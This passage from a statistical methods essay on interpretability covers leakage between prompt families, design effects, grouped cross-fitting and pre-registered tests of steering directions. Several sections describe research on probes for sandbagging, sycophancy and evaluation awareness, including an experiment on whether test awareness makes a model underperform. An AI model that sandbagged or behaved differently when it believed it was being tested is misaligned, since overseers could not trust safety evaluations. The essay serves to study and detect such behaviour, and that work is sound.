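Leakage can also lower a score. Suppose half the variance in the activations comes from the claim, confidence has no effect on them, and the confident and hesitant versions of each claim are on opposite sides of the split. A confident prompt in discovery pulls the direction towards its claim, so the hesitant version in evaluation scores as confident. The expected gap is −6.4 standard deviations, and the AUROC is close to 0.

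Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a milder case in a probe for conflicts between a passage and what the model remembers. The training data came in pairs with opposite labels. At layer 8, the probe's held-out accuracy was 24% when Yen split the rows at random and 56% when each pair stayed together. Keeping pairs together also helps when computing a difference in means, because whatever the two versions share cancels out.

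Each family must also stay on the same side when the data set changes. If the analyst adds prompts and shuffles again, some old evaluation items move into discovery, even with the same random seed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) avoids this with a hash, a fixed function that turns the family's name into a number, which determines its side.

### Families that are hard to see

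Two templates for one question belong together because both prompts have the same answer. Questions that only overlap are harder to group. *KinyaMed* (2026) builds sentences from a stock of phrases and puts two phrases in one group if the longer contains the shorter, or contains its parts in the same order. A check for exact matches would miss the leakage between them, although a model trained on the longer phrase has seen every character of the shorter one. If A overlaps with B and B with C, all three must stay together. The grouping software also needs checking, because in this corpus a program removed the final full stop from each phrase before inserting it into a sentence, so complete sentences no longer matched their own source and some rows went to the wrong group.

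Translations of a question share its facts, numbers and correct answer, so they should stay on the same side of the split unless the claim is about new languages. Even then, the new languages should be tested with new questions, or the direction may succeed by tracking a question from the data used to fit it.

Many questions may instead share one template. Holding out questions then leaves the template on both sides of the split, and part of the fitted direction may reflect the template. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven kinds of prompt and found that they gave different steering directions for the same behaviour, but that these worked about equally well. A direction can therefore depend on its template and still work on others, but only a test on other templates will show whether it does.

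A shared persona or instruction is a bigger problem because it often coincides with the label. Suppose every prompt in one class tells the model to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and no prompt in the other class does. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction, even if the analyst carefully separates the training and test questions. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

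The same researchers trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The 38-point drop for sandbagging matches the top of the reported range, so that figure may come from the change of model and not from filtering alone. Either way, the near-chance score on these models shows that the sandbagging probe mostly detected text rather than the behaviour itself.

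In the extreme case, each label has only one family. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems each from a different benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. After they used regression to remove the benchmark's identity and two features of format from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that format explains all of the separation, but accuracy would have fallen even if the probe had detected reasoning type, because subtracting each benchmark's average also subtracts each type's average. No split of these data can distinguish the two explanations, so the analyst needs several sources for each label.

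Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its label to test probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests classified 94.5% of user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten as benchmark questions, but classified none of the casually worded test prompts as evaluation. A probe trained on all four combinations of context and format misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified all the casual test prompts correctly.

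The evidence for that success is weaker than the evidence for the failure. Each rewritten request has its original in the same data, and the paper reports an ordinary 80/20 split without stating that each pair was kept on the same side. All the casual test prompts also came from one collection of dialogues, which the probe could have learned to recognise.

### Choosing the grouping from the claim

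The right grouping depends on what the analyst wants to conclude.

| Claim: the direction carries the effect on | Keep together | Discovery and evaluation may share |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | All wordings and translations of a question, and questions that share its facts | Templates and framings |
| New wordings | All items with the same template or framing phrase | Questions |
| New tasks | Each whole task or source | As little as possible |

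A company whose product always uses one system prompt doesn't need to show that a direction works with other prompts. The broadest claim is also the hardest to support, as Shih and colleagues found when they moved their directions between facts about states and facts about countries.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe the same choice in brain imaging. A researcher who shows people a few nouns and verbs can conclude that a region responds more to "chair" and "house" than to "run" and "pay", or that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The second conclusion requires treating the words as a sample from a larger population. They found that 63 of 100 randomly chosen experiments needed this treatment, and that the usual method inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of the data sets they reanalysed. *When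 Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes a similar point for economists. Standard errors that allow for clusters are correct for a population with further, unseen clusters, while those without the allowance can be correct for the population already sampled.

Groupings often cross. Suppose the analyst words claims about each of 20 subjects in four templates, which gives 80 combinations, and wants to claim that the direction works for new subjects in new wordings. Merging every pair of items that share a subject or a template would put all 80 combinations in one family. Instead, she can hold out four subjects and one template:

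| | Three discovery templates | Held-out template |
|---|---|---|
| 16 discovery subjects | 48 combinations, for fitting | 16, to test new wordings |
| Four held-out subjects | 12, to test new subjects | 4, to test both at once |

She fits the direction on the 48 combinations only. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same rule, fitting its models only on observations that share neither grouping with the held-out block. Her main result rests on only four combinations unless she rotates the blocks. The other two cells can help explain a failure. If the direction works on new subjects but fails on the new template, she can start by examining the template. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* describes a similar scheme for predicting interactions between proteins, which scores test pairs separately depending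 on whether both, one or neither of their proteins appear in the training data.

Some statisticians think that grouping is overused. Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, proved that random splits which ignore correlation still remove the main bias from many estimates of causal effects. In their simulations, such splits did as well as grouped ones or better. But their theorem assumes that the fitted model approaches the true one quickly as data accumulate and that correlation between items is limited. The first assumption may fail for a direction fitted to 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, which can be almost all noise. They also accept that grouping is justified when the aim is to estimate error on new data, as it is when an analyst tests whether her direction works on subjects she hasn't used.

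### A layer that recognised the wrong thing

In June 2026 an independent researcher reported an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the choice of family changed the choice of layer. The experiment tested whether a direction for "this is a test" causes the model to sandbag. If it does, safety tests could underestimate what a model can do. Each question appeared in test and deployment framings and in benchmark and natural formats. The test and deployment versions in a matched pair differed only in a short marker phrase. The direction was a difference in means.

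On held-out questions with the training phrases, the direction at layer 24 separated the two framings with an AUROC of about 0.99. On new phrases it scored 0.635, about the same as a baseline of 0.64 built from random directions, prompt length and format. Earlier layers did much better there, with 0.910 at layer 8, 0.898 at layer 12 and 0.865 at layer 14. To support a claim about test awareness, the split needed to hold out the marker phrases. It held out only questions, so the same phrases were on both sides, and the direction at layer 24 had apparently captured features of those particular phrases.

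The researcher had decided in advance to choose the layer by its performance on new phrases, and so moved the main steering test from layer 24 to layer 12 before seeing any steering results. In the test, the model was instructed to sandbag on 300 multiple-choice questions. At layer 12, steering along the direction at +2 instead of −2 lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. This was well short of the 5-point criterion and not distinguishable from the effects of 24 random directions (p = 0.20). At layer 24, the same change in steering moved accuracy by 11.3 points in the wrong direction, and random directions had effects at least as large. An analyst who had kept layer 24 and skipped the random directions could have mistaken a general disturbance for a causal effect.

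The null result at layer 12 is weak evidence that test awareness has no influence on sandbagging. The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of instructions to sandbag. The steering was also weak. On harmless prompts, even the strongest setting barely changed the model's output probabilities (a KL divergence of about 0.001). With only 24 random directions for comparison, the real direction had to rank above all of them to be significant at 0.05. By contrast, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed the behaviour of three open reasoning models, though the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

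Parts of the detection result are also unclear. The researcher's main AUROC on new phrases is about 0.81, but the results by layer give 0.898 for layer 12. The lower figure may be an average over layers, but the write-up does not explain it. The researcher also calls layer 12 the best at generalising, although layer 8 scored slightly higher. These problems do not change the finding that layer 24 was at the baseline on new phrases.

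### When 500 items are worth 75

Keeping families together makes the test fair, but the usual standard error will still be too small if it treats every item as independent. Suppose each family has m items, each item's effect has variance σ², and any two effects in the same family have correlation ρ. The sum of a family's effects has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so the variance of the family's average is

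(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of items n by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 500 items in 25 families of 20, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 and the effective sample size is 500/6.7 ≈ 75. If the standard deviation of the effect is 50 percentage points, the standard error is 5.8 points, compared with 2.2 under the usual formula for independent items. Doubling the number of items in each family raises the effective sample size only to 79, and adding more items to the same 25 families cannot raise it above 25/0.3 ≈ 83. Doubling the number of families, with 20 items in each, raises it to 149.

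Even a weak correlation within families matters when the families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language-model tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, computed with and without accounting for families of related items. The last two columns below follow from the ratios of these standard errors, assuming families of equal size.

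| Benchmark | Items | Families | Ratio of standard errors | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM (translated arithmetic problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |

These correlations are for scores, but the relevant correlation is between the *effects* of the analyst's intervention, and it may be higher or lower. She doesn't have to know it in advance, because she can average the effect within each family and treat the 25 averages as her data, or resample whole families when she computes a confidence interval.

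### An average that hides its families

An average effect can be real even when nearly every family shows none. Suppose the analyst has 100 pairs of prompts in 20 families of five. Interchange along her direction changes the answer in all five pairs of one family and in none of the other 95 pairs, so the average effect is 5 percentage points. If she treats the pairs as independent, the standard error is 2.2 points and p ≈ 0.025, so the direction appears to mediate the effect of confidence on agreement in general. If she uses the 20 family averages instead, the standard error is 5 points, as large as the effect. When only one family responds, the average and this standard error are always equal, however large the response is.

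*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case from the task in which a model completes a sentence about two people. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, had found a feature that seemed to matter for the task when tested on all the sentences. But the feature's activations showed that it was involved only in one template variant, in which the repeated name is also the first to appear.

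Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* when they examined steering item by item on 40 data sets. In several data sets, steering moved almost half of the items away from the intended behaviour, even where the average moved towards it. Some of the variation was related to the answer format. On some data sets, models were easier to steer when the intended answer was "A" rather than "B", and on others the reverse was true, although the researchers had balanced the letters when they fitted the directions. Balancing a feature in discovery therefore does not guarantee that a direction works equally well for each value of it.

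The analyst should report the effect for each family of items alongside the average. She should choose these families before she sees the effects, since she could otherwise keep regrouping the items until some pattern appeared.

She should also expect the family results to vary by chance. If the true effect is 12 points in every family and the standard deviation across pairs is 50 points, a family of five pairs has a standard error of 22 points, and about six of the 20 families will show a negative effect by chance. If effects within families are strongly correlated, more pairs per family would add little precision to the overall average. They would still help her distinguish a direction that fails in six families from one that works in all 20.

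## Grouped cross-fitting, step by step

Holding out whole families uses up data quickly. If the analyst fits her direction on ten of the 20 subjects and tests it on the other ten, she uses each subject for only one purpose. Grouped cross-fitting lets her use every family for both fitting and testing, though never at the same time.

### The procedure

1. Divide the families at random into K groups, called folds. Put all the items of a family in the same fold.
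2. Set one fold aside. Using only the other folds, fit the direction and make every other choice that depends on data, such as the layer, the token position and the dose.
3. Freeze those choices, intervene on the items in the fold that was set aside, and record the effect on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has had its turn.
5. Average the effects within each family, then average the results across families.

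In symbols, let Sₖ be everything the analyst settled without looking at fold k, and let k(g) be the fold that contains family g. If family g has m_g items and there are G families, the estimate is

θ̂_g = (1/m_g) × Σ δᵢ(S_k(g)), summed over the items i in family g,

θ̂ = (1/G) × Σ θ̂_g, summed over all families.

With 20 subjects and five folds, she fits each direction on 16 subjects and tests it on four. In the earlier example with a true separation of 3 standard deviations, fitting on 80 prompts per class instead of 50 raises the gap on new prompts from about 0.7 to 0.85 standard deviations. She also gets a test result for all 100 pairs instead of 50.

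K can be as large as the number of families, so that each family is its own fold. Aamir and Bin Adil did this with trivia questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) did it with whole subject areas, in a study of how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. On held-out pairs of questions, ablating the fitted direction left an average of 6% of that influence, while ablating a random direction left 99 to 100%.

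### Six families in three folds

Suppose an analyst has six subjects with five matched pairs of prompts each, and two candidate layers, 10 and 14. She measures how many percentage points the model's probability of agreeing rises when she replaces the value of z in a hesitant run with its value from the confident run.

She sets aside rivers and metals. To choose a layer, she fits on three of the remaining four subjects and tests on the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been the test subject. Layer 14 has the higher average across the four tests, so she refits the direction at layer 14 on all four subjects and tests it on rivers and metals. She repeats this for the other two folds.

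| Fold set aside | Layer 10, average on the other four | Layer 14, average on the other four | Layer used | Effects on the fold set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, metals | 3 | 6 | 14 | 8 and 2 |
| Birds, painters | 6 | 7 | 14 | 9 and −2 |
| Planets, wars | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 and 4 |

The cross-fitted estimate is (8 + 2 + 9 − 2 + 6 + 4)/6 = 4.5 percentage points.

Averaging within families first matters when the families differ in size. If there were 25 pairs about birds and five about each of the other subjects, a plain average over the 50 pairs would be 6.3 points, because half of them would be about birds, the subject with the largest effect. The average over families estimates the effect on a new subject, which is what she wants to know.

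### Why the choice of layer belongs inside each training part

Choosing the layer separately for each fold is called nested selection. It looks wasteful, and the analyst might be tempted to run the whole rotation once at each layer and report the better one. Every effect would still come from a direction fitted without the family it was tested on. Suppose she does so and gets these effects:

| | Rivers | Metals | Birds | Painters | Planets | Wars | Average |
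|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer 14 | 8 | 2 | 9 | −2 | 15 | 4 | 6 |

She would choose layer 14 and report 6 points instead of 4.5. But layer 14 comes out ahead only because of the planets, since the effects for the other five subjects add up to 24 at layer 10 and 21 at layer 14. She would therefore be using the planets' unusually large effect both to choose the layer and to score it. With two layers this bias is small, but with 30 independent layers it can reach the two standard errors calculated earlier.

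Choosing the layer by majority across folds doesn't solve the problem. She chose layer 14 in two of the three folds, so she might average the effects there over all six subjects, which gives the same 6 points. But every subject helped to fit the directions in two of the three rounds, so every subject influenced the choice of layer.

A simulation in which variables stand in for layers shows how much harm this can do. Cai, Hejazi and Hubbard (2017), in *Data-adaptive statistics for multiple hypothesis testing in high-dimensional settings*, generated a million variables, only ten of which responded to a treatment. They ranked the variables on each training part, kept the 15 with the best average rank over all folds, and averaged the held-out estimates for those 15. They report that seven of the ten real effects were significant. The other eight variables on the list had no effect, but all had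 adjusted p-values below 0.0001. Each estimate was computed on data held out from that fold's ranking, but the final list used the rankings from all folds and so depended on those same data. The simulation gives reason to doubt the same paper's finding that 19 of 30 selected microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) differed between workers exposed to benzene and unexposed ones. An ordinary correction over all 5,639 microRNAs found no differences.

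Nesting takes more computation. With five folds, 160 prompts in each training part and 30 layers, the inner rotation requires 5 × 160 × 30 = 24,000 interventions, compared with 200 for the outer one. Choosing the layer by AUROC avoids nearly all of this extra computation because it needs only stored activations. However, the analyst may then pick a layer where the direction is easy to read but has little effect.

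### Cross-validation, cross-fitting and a single split

Cross-validation uses the same rotation to estimate how well a kind of model predicts new data. Analysts usually do this to compare several kinds of model, then refit the best one on all the data and discard the models from the folds. Cross-fitting keeps the held-out results because they make up the reported estimate, such as an indirect effect. In the example with six subjects, the inner rotation that picks the layer is cross-validation and the outer one is cross-fitting. A single split has no rotation and tests one direction once.

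The name "cross-fitting" comes from Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2018), in *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters*, though *Non-parametric targeted Bayesian estimation of class proportions in unlabeled data* (2019) credits Zheng and van der Laan with using the idea in a related method in 2011. The economists wanted to measure the effect of a treatment when many background variables also influence the outcome. Suppose a patient's outcome is

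Y = θD + g(X) + U,

where D is the dose of a drug, X is the patient's background, U is chance and θ is the effect of interest. The researcher trains a model to predict g(X), the part of the outcome due to background, and subtracts the prediction from Y.

If the researcher trains that model on the same patients she uses to estimate θ, it may partly memorise their outcomes. Suppose each prediction lies a tenth of the way from the correct g(X) to the patient's actual outcome. Subtracting the prediction from the outcome leaves 0.9 × (θD + U), so the estimated effect of the drug is 10% too small. A model cannot memorise the outcomes of patients it wasn't trained on, so the researcher trains it on one half of the patients and estimates θ on the other. She then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two estimates.

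More data does not always remove the bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a case in which the memorised fraction shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error, so the confidence interval becomes increasingly misleading. They also found that four or five folds usually worked better than two, because each model has more data to learn from.

Simulations suggest how much cross-fitting helps. Zivich and Breskin (2020), in *Machine learning for causal inference*, simulated 2,000 studies of statins and heart disease with 3,000 patients each. The 95% confidence intervals from two standard methods contained the true effect 91.1% and 89.5% of the time without cross-fitting, and 95.6% and 95.0% of the time with it. The difference can be much larger in small samples. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*,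 tested a neural network that makes predictions from examples in its input without retraining. With 200 observations and no cross-fitting, its intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time, even in a simple scenario.

Cross-fitting does not correct every error in the auxiliary models. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), cross-fitting reduced the average bias from 142 to 47 for an estimator designed so that small errors in its two auxiliary models nearly cancel. Two estimators without that design had biases of 595 and 756 even with cross-fitting. An analyst who performs interchanges on a network does not need that design, because she measures the counterfactual answer directly instead of predicting it.

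### Each fold has its own direction

Both halves of the drug study estimate the same θ, and the prediction model is only a tool for estimating it. In the search for a direction, however, the analyst fits the mediator itself, so five folds give five directions, perhaps at different layers, each with its own indirect effect.

Let ψ(Sₖ) be the average effect that the direction and settings from round k would have on new families. With folds of equal size, grouped cross-fitting estimates

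[ψ(S₁) + ψ(S₂) + … + ψ(S_K)] / K.

Statisticians call this a data-adaptive target parameter, because the data determine both the quantity the analyst estimates and its estimated value. Cai and colleagues state that, for this to be legitimate, the choice of what to estimate in a fold may depend on the other folds but never on that fold. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) defines its target in the same way for clinical trials that can add patients from outside data, deciding separately in each fold which data to use. In *A CV-TMLE global test approach to improve power* (2026), the choice is how to weight several symptoms in a combined measure of a rare disease.

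The closest precedent comes from environmental health. *Unveiling Causal Mediation Pathways in High-Dimensional Mixed Exposures* (McCoy, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding mediators when people are exposed to several pollutants at once, each of which might act through inflammation, hormones or some other intermediate. Five exposures and five possible mediators give 25 pathways, and nobody knows beforehand which of them matter. The method searches for pathways on all folds but one, using cross-validation within those folds to pick the best model for the search, and then estimates direct and indirect effects on the remaining fold.

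Ten folds can produce ten different pathways. McCoy and colleagues warn that the pooled estimate is then hard to interpret, so they also report the result for each fold. Directions raise the same problem. If half of the rounds find a direction with an effect of 12 points and the other half find one with no effect, the average is 6 points, although no direction has that effect. The average still fairly describes the discovery procedure, because it is the effect an analyst can expect on average when applying that procedure to a similar set of families.

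### Checking that the folds found the same thing

The analyst should therefore report how similar the directions are, wherever they come from the same layer. The obvious measure is the cosine similarity, but comparing the directions from the K rounds gives a flattering answer because their training data overlap. With five folds, any two rounds share three-quarters of their training families. If the activations are pure noise, the differences in means from two rounds have a cosine of about

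(K − 2)/(K − 1) = 3/4 = 0.75.

With ten folds it would be 0.89, and the analyst might take this for strong agreement.

Fitting one direction on each half of the families avoids the problem, because two directions fitted to noise would then have a cosine near zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used such a design. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction on 50 items and ablated it on the other 50, then swapped the two sets. The ablation reduced the behaviour by more than half the first time and by even more the second time. The high cosine between the two difference-in-means directions, mentioned earlier, is good evidence that they captured largely the same thing, though this could include features that all the items share.

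A low cosine is harder to interpret, because two fitted directions can both contain the true direction and still have a low cosine if they also contain a lot of unrelated noise. In the example with a true separation of 3 standard deviations, directions fitted on separate halves of the prompts would have an expected cosine of about 9/(9 + 164) = 0.05.

To make a claim about a single direction, the analyst has to test that direction. She can set aside five of her 20 subjects and cross-fit on the other 15. If the result is promising, she fits one direction on all 15, at the layer selected in the most rounds, and tests it once on the five she set aside. Selecting the layer this way doesn't bias the final test, because those five subjects weren't used in the selection.

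### Signs and scales

The sign of a direction is sometimes arbitrary. For example, a principal component describes an axis, so software may return v in one round and −v in the next. This doesn't affect interchange or ablation, because the sign of z changes along with that of v, but it reverses the steering. If adding 2v raises agreement by 10 points in one fold and lowers it by 10 in another, the average is zero even though the direction works equally well in both.

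The analyst should fix the sign on the training part, for instance by requiring confident prompts to have the higher average z. She must not flip it to make the held-out effect positive. If the true effect is zero and each fold's result has a standard error of 5 points, flipping the negative results would produce an average of about 4 points. A difference in means has no sign ambiguity as long as she always subtracts the same class.

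Scores from different folds may also be on different scales. Suppose one fold's direction gives a confident prompt a z of 12 and a hesitant one 10, while another fold's direction gives 3 and 1. Each fold separates its own prompts perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 1.0. But if the analyst pools the four scores, the confident prompt with a score of 3 ranks below the hesitant one with 10, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Pooling can also raise the AUROC if the fold with the higher scores contains a larger share of confident prompts.

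O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, avoid this by comparing two items only when the same fitted model has scored both. The analyst can do the same by computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results. For the same reason, she should calibrate any steering dose separately in each round, on that round's training data.

### How uncertain the average is

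The simplest standard error treats the family averages as independent results. In the example with six subjects, the averages have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the standard error is 4.1/√6 = 1.7. With so few families, she should use the t distribution, which gives a 95% interval of 4.5 ± 2.57 × 1.7, or about 0.2 to 8.8 points.

She could instead resample the families, drawing six subjects at random with replacement many times and recomputing the average each time. With six families, this makes the standard error about 9% too small, and the usual normal interval, 1.5 to 7.5 points, is much too narrow. She could also use a sign-flip test, which computes how often the average would be at least as far from zero if each family's effect were equally likely to be positive or negative. Six of the 64 possible sign combinations give an average that far from zero, so p = 6/64 = 0.09. The t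 interval excludes zero but the sign-flip test does not reach 0.05, and with six families there is no good way to decide between them. With five families, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.06, so the sign-flip test could never reach 0.05, which also limits what a final test on five subjects can show.

The families' results are not quite independent either, because in five-fold cross-fitting each family contributes to four of the five directions. One odd family can therefore affect the results for most of the others. O'Connell and Speiser note that every observation influences a cross-validated estimate both through its own held-out score and through the models trained on it. They cite Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

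Resampling the finished family averages captures only the first of these influences, which is how much the result depends on the families the analyst tested, given the directions she had already fitted. It does not show how different the directions and layers might have been if she had started with other families. The interval can still be valid for a narrower question. O'Connell and Speiser describe a result by Bayle and colleagues that intervals based on the spread of held-out scores are valid, in large samples, for the average performance of the K models fitted in that run.

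To include the uncertainty from discovery, she would have to repeat the entire rotation on each resampled set of families. If a subject appears twice in a resample, both copies must go into the same fold, or the direction will be tested on data used to fit it. The result is still approximate. A resample of 20 families contains only about 13 different ones, so its directions will be noisier than the originals. Zivich and Breskin also note that nobody knows whether such resampling is generally valid for methods that adapt to the data.

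If she only wants to test whether there is an effect, she can use the permutation test described earlier and rerun the whole rotation for each shuffle. The shuffled runs have the same overlap between training sets as the real run, so the comparison accounts for that overlap. *What Would Falsify It?* used a version of this test, refitting the shuffled direction for every held-out item and using it in the same intervention as the real direction.

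The random division into folds adds some noise of its own. Zivich and Breskin took one simulated data set, divided it in 100 different ways, and got estimates of the drug's effect on risk that ranged from −0.15 to −0.08 with the same method. They report the median, as Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend. For the variance, both use the median over divisions of

(variance within the division) + (its estimate − the median estimate)².

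Repeating the division removes the dependence on one particular random split, but it doesn't increase the number of subjects. Each repeat should also be a complete rotation, in which every subject is in the test set exactly once. O'Connell and Speiser show that drawing a new random test set each time adds variance, because some observations end up in more test sets than others.

### When a single split is better

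Cross-fitting works only if the analyst can repeat the entire discovery procedure without using her own judgement. If she looks at a plot of the training results in the first round and decides to drop a template, she has already seen most of the families she will test in later rounds. She needs a single split unless a program can make the decision afresh in each round.

A single split is also the natural choice if she wants to publish or use one particular direction, for instance to monitor a model. Holding out families for testing matters little when she can easily write more. A single split also needs only one fit instead of five, which helps when fitting takes a lot of compute, as it can for a subspace learned by gradient descent. Cross-fitting is most useful when she has only a few dozen families, can't easily find more, and has a procedure that runs from start to finish without her.

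## Fixing layers, metrics and thresholds in advance

An analyst who has fitted her direction and chosen her layer without looking at the test families can still choose among tests. Three measures of agreement (a label, a probability or a score difference) and two ways of treating unclear replies give her six analyses of the same data. If the direction has no effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 26% if the results are independent (1 − 0.95⁶) and somewhat lower if they are correlated. If she reports only the best result, readers can't know about the other five.

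In pre-registration, the analyst makes a dated record of the planned tests before she opens the test data, and she cannot change it afterwards. A held-out set already requires her to settle every choice first, but the record lets other people check that she did. It also lists the planned tests, so they will notice if a failed one is not reported.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the main obstacle to progress in the field was a shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses. They complained in particular that researchers seldom stated what result they would expect if they were wrong.

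### What a plan contains

A good plan is specific enough that someone else could run the test from it and reach the same conclusion. The plan below is for the agreement example. The analyst treats her 200 prompts as discovery data and writes five claims about each of 40 new subjects, which gives her 200 new matched pairs for the test.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | At layer 14, direction v carries part of the effect of confident wording on agreement, for new subjects in the same templates |
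| Families and split | Each subject is a family; 20 old subjects for discovery, 40 new ones for evaluation |
| Model | Named weights, numerical precision and software version |
| Token position | Last token before the answer |
| Layer | 14, which had the largest average effect when each discovery subject was held out in turn |
| Fitting method | Difference in means over all 200 discovery prompts |
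| Intervention | Replace z in the hesitant run with its value from the confident run |
| Primary metric | Change in the probability of agreeing, averaged within subjects and then across them |
| Smallest effect that counts | 5 percentage points |
| Null distribution | The same interchange along 199 directions, each refitted after randomly swapping labels within claims; the real effect must exceed at least 190 of them |
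| Exclusions | Drop a pair if "agree" and "disagree" together have a probability below 90% in either unmodified run |
| Validity check | Replacing the whole activation must raise agreement by at least 10 points; otherwise the test is unscoreable |
| Pass | Estimate of at least 5 points, 95% interval above zero, and the null distribution beaten |
| Not specific | As for a pass, but the null distribution not beaten |
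| Fail | 95% interval entirely below 5 points |
| Unclear | Any other result |

A plan can also fix the rule for choosing a layer instead of the layer itself, as the researcher in the test-awareness experiment did. Cross-fitting needs such a rule if each fold selects its own layer.

The analyst should also check that the test is precise enough to fail a direction that has no effect. Suppose the effect on the probability of agreeing has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs and a correlation of 0.1 within subjects. The standard error is then 1.7 points, and a direction with no effect will fail the test 85% of the time. With yes-or-no labels and a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same direction would fail only 22% of the time and usually come out as "unclear". She can estimate both standard deviations from the discovery data before choosing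 a metric.

### Wrong signs in five models

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) registered their predictions for *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of mathematical solutions that go wrong at a single plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while expanding a determinant. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, but it answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers wanted to know which layers produce the sign and whether intervening there would change it.

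They studied five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 solutions for discovery and held out 2,253 others, with correct and incorrect solutions in both sets. The held-out solutions came from new problems, and they dropped any problem that duplicated a discovery problem, which removed 59 of 206 for Qwen. They allowed themselves to restart a run if it crashed, but not if they disliked the result.

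On the discovery data, they measured how strongly each layer's output favoured the written sign over the other, and chose two or three late layers in each model. They computed the direction from the model's weights, without fitting it to any prompts. The model has a weight vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as a possible next token, and the direction is the difference between the vectors for minus and plus, after a rescaling. It therefore cannot reflect chance features of the discovery prompts, so the main risk of circularity lay in the choice of layers, doses and measures.

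Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, the researchers committed six plans to git, one for each model and a second for Llama on integration by parts. Each commit also contained the held-out data and the list of chosen layers. The scorecard covers six predictions per model, most with a numerical threshold. For example, one prediction for Llama was that the written sign's lead over the other sign would peak at layer 60 or later in at least 60% of held-out determinant errors, and it did so in 79%.

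For the steering test, they took the outputs of two chosen layers at the token just before the sign and subtracted three times the component along the sign direction. They counted how often this flipped the model's preference between the two signs. The table gives the results for held-out errors in which the model had written a minus. The second column uses both sets of data and leaves out errors where the model had no clear preference.

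| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter of the layers | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration by parts | Registered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 | 1 passed, 4 near-misses |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 5 passed, 1 missed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 | 6 passed |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 | 5 passed, 1 near-miss |
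| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 | 6 passed |

A random direction of matched size flipped only one of 923 errors across both datasets, so the effect depends on the direction. The best result, 13 of 14, comes from a sample so small that its 95% interval runs from 66% to almost 100%. That result falls under the separate Llama plan for integration by parts, where the results met 11 of 12 thresholds and don't count toward the overall score.

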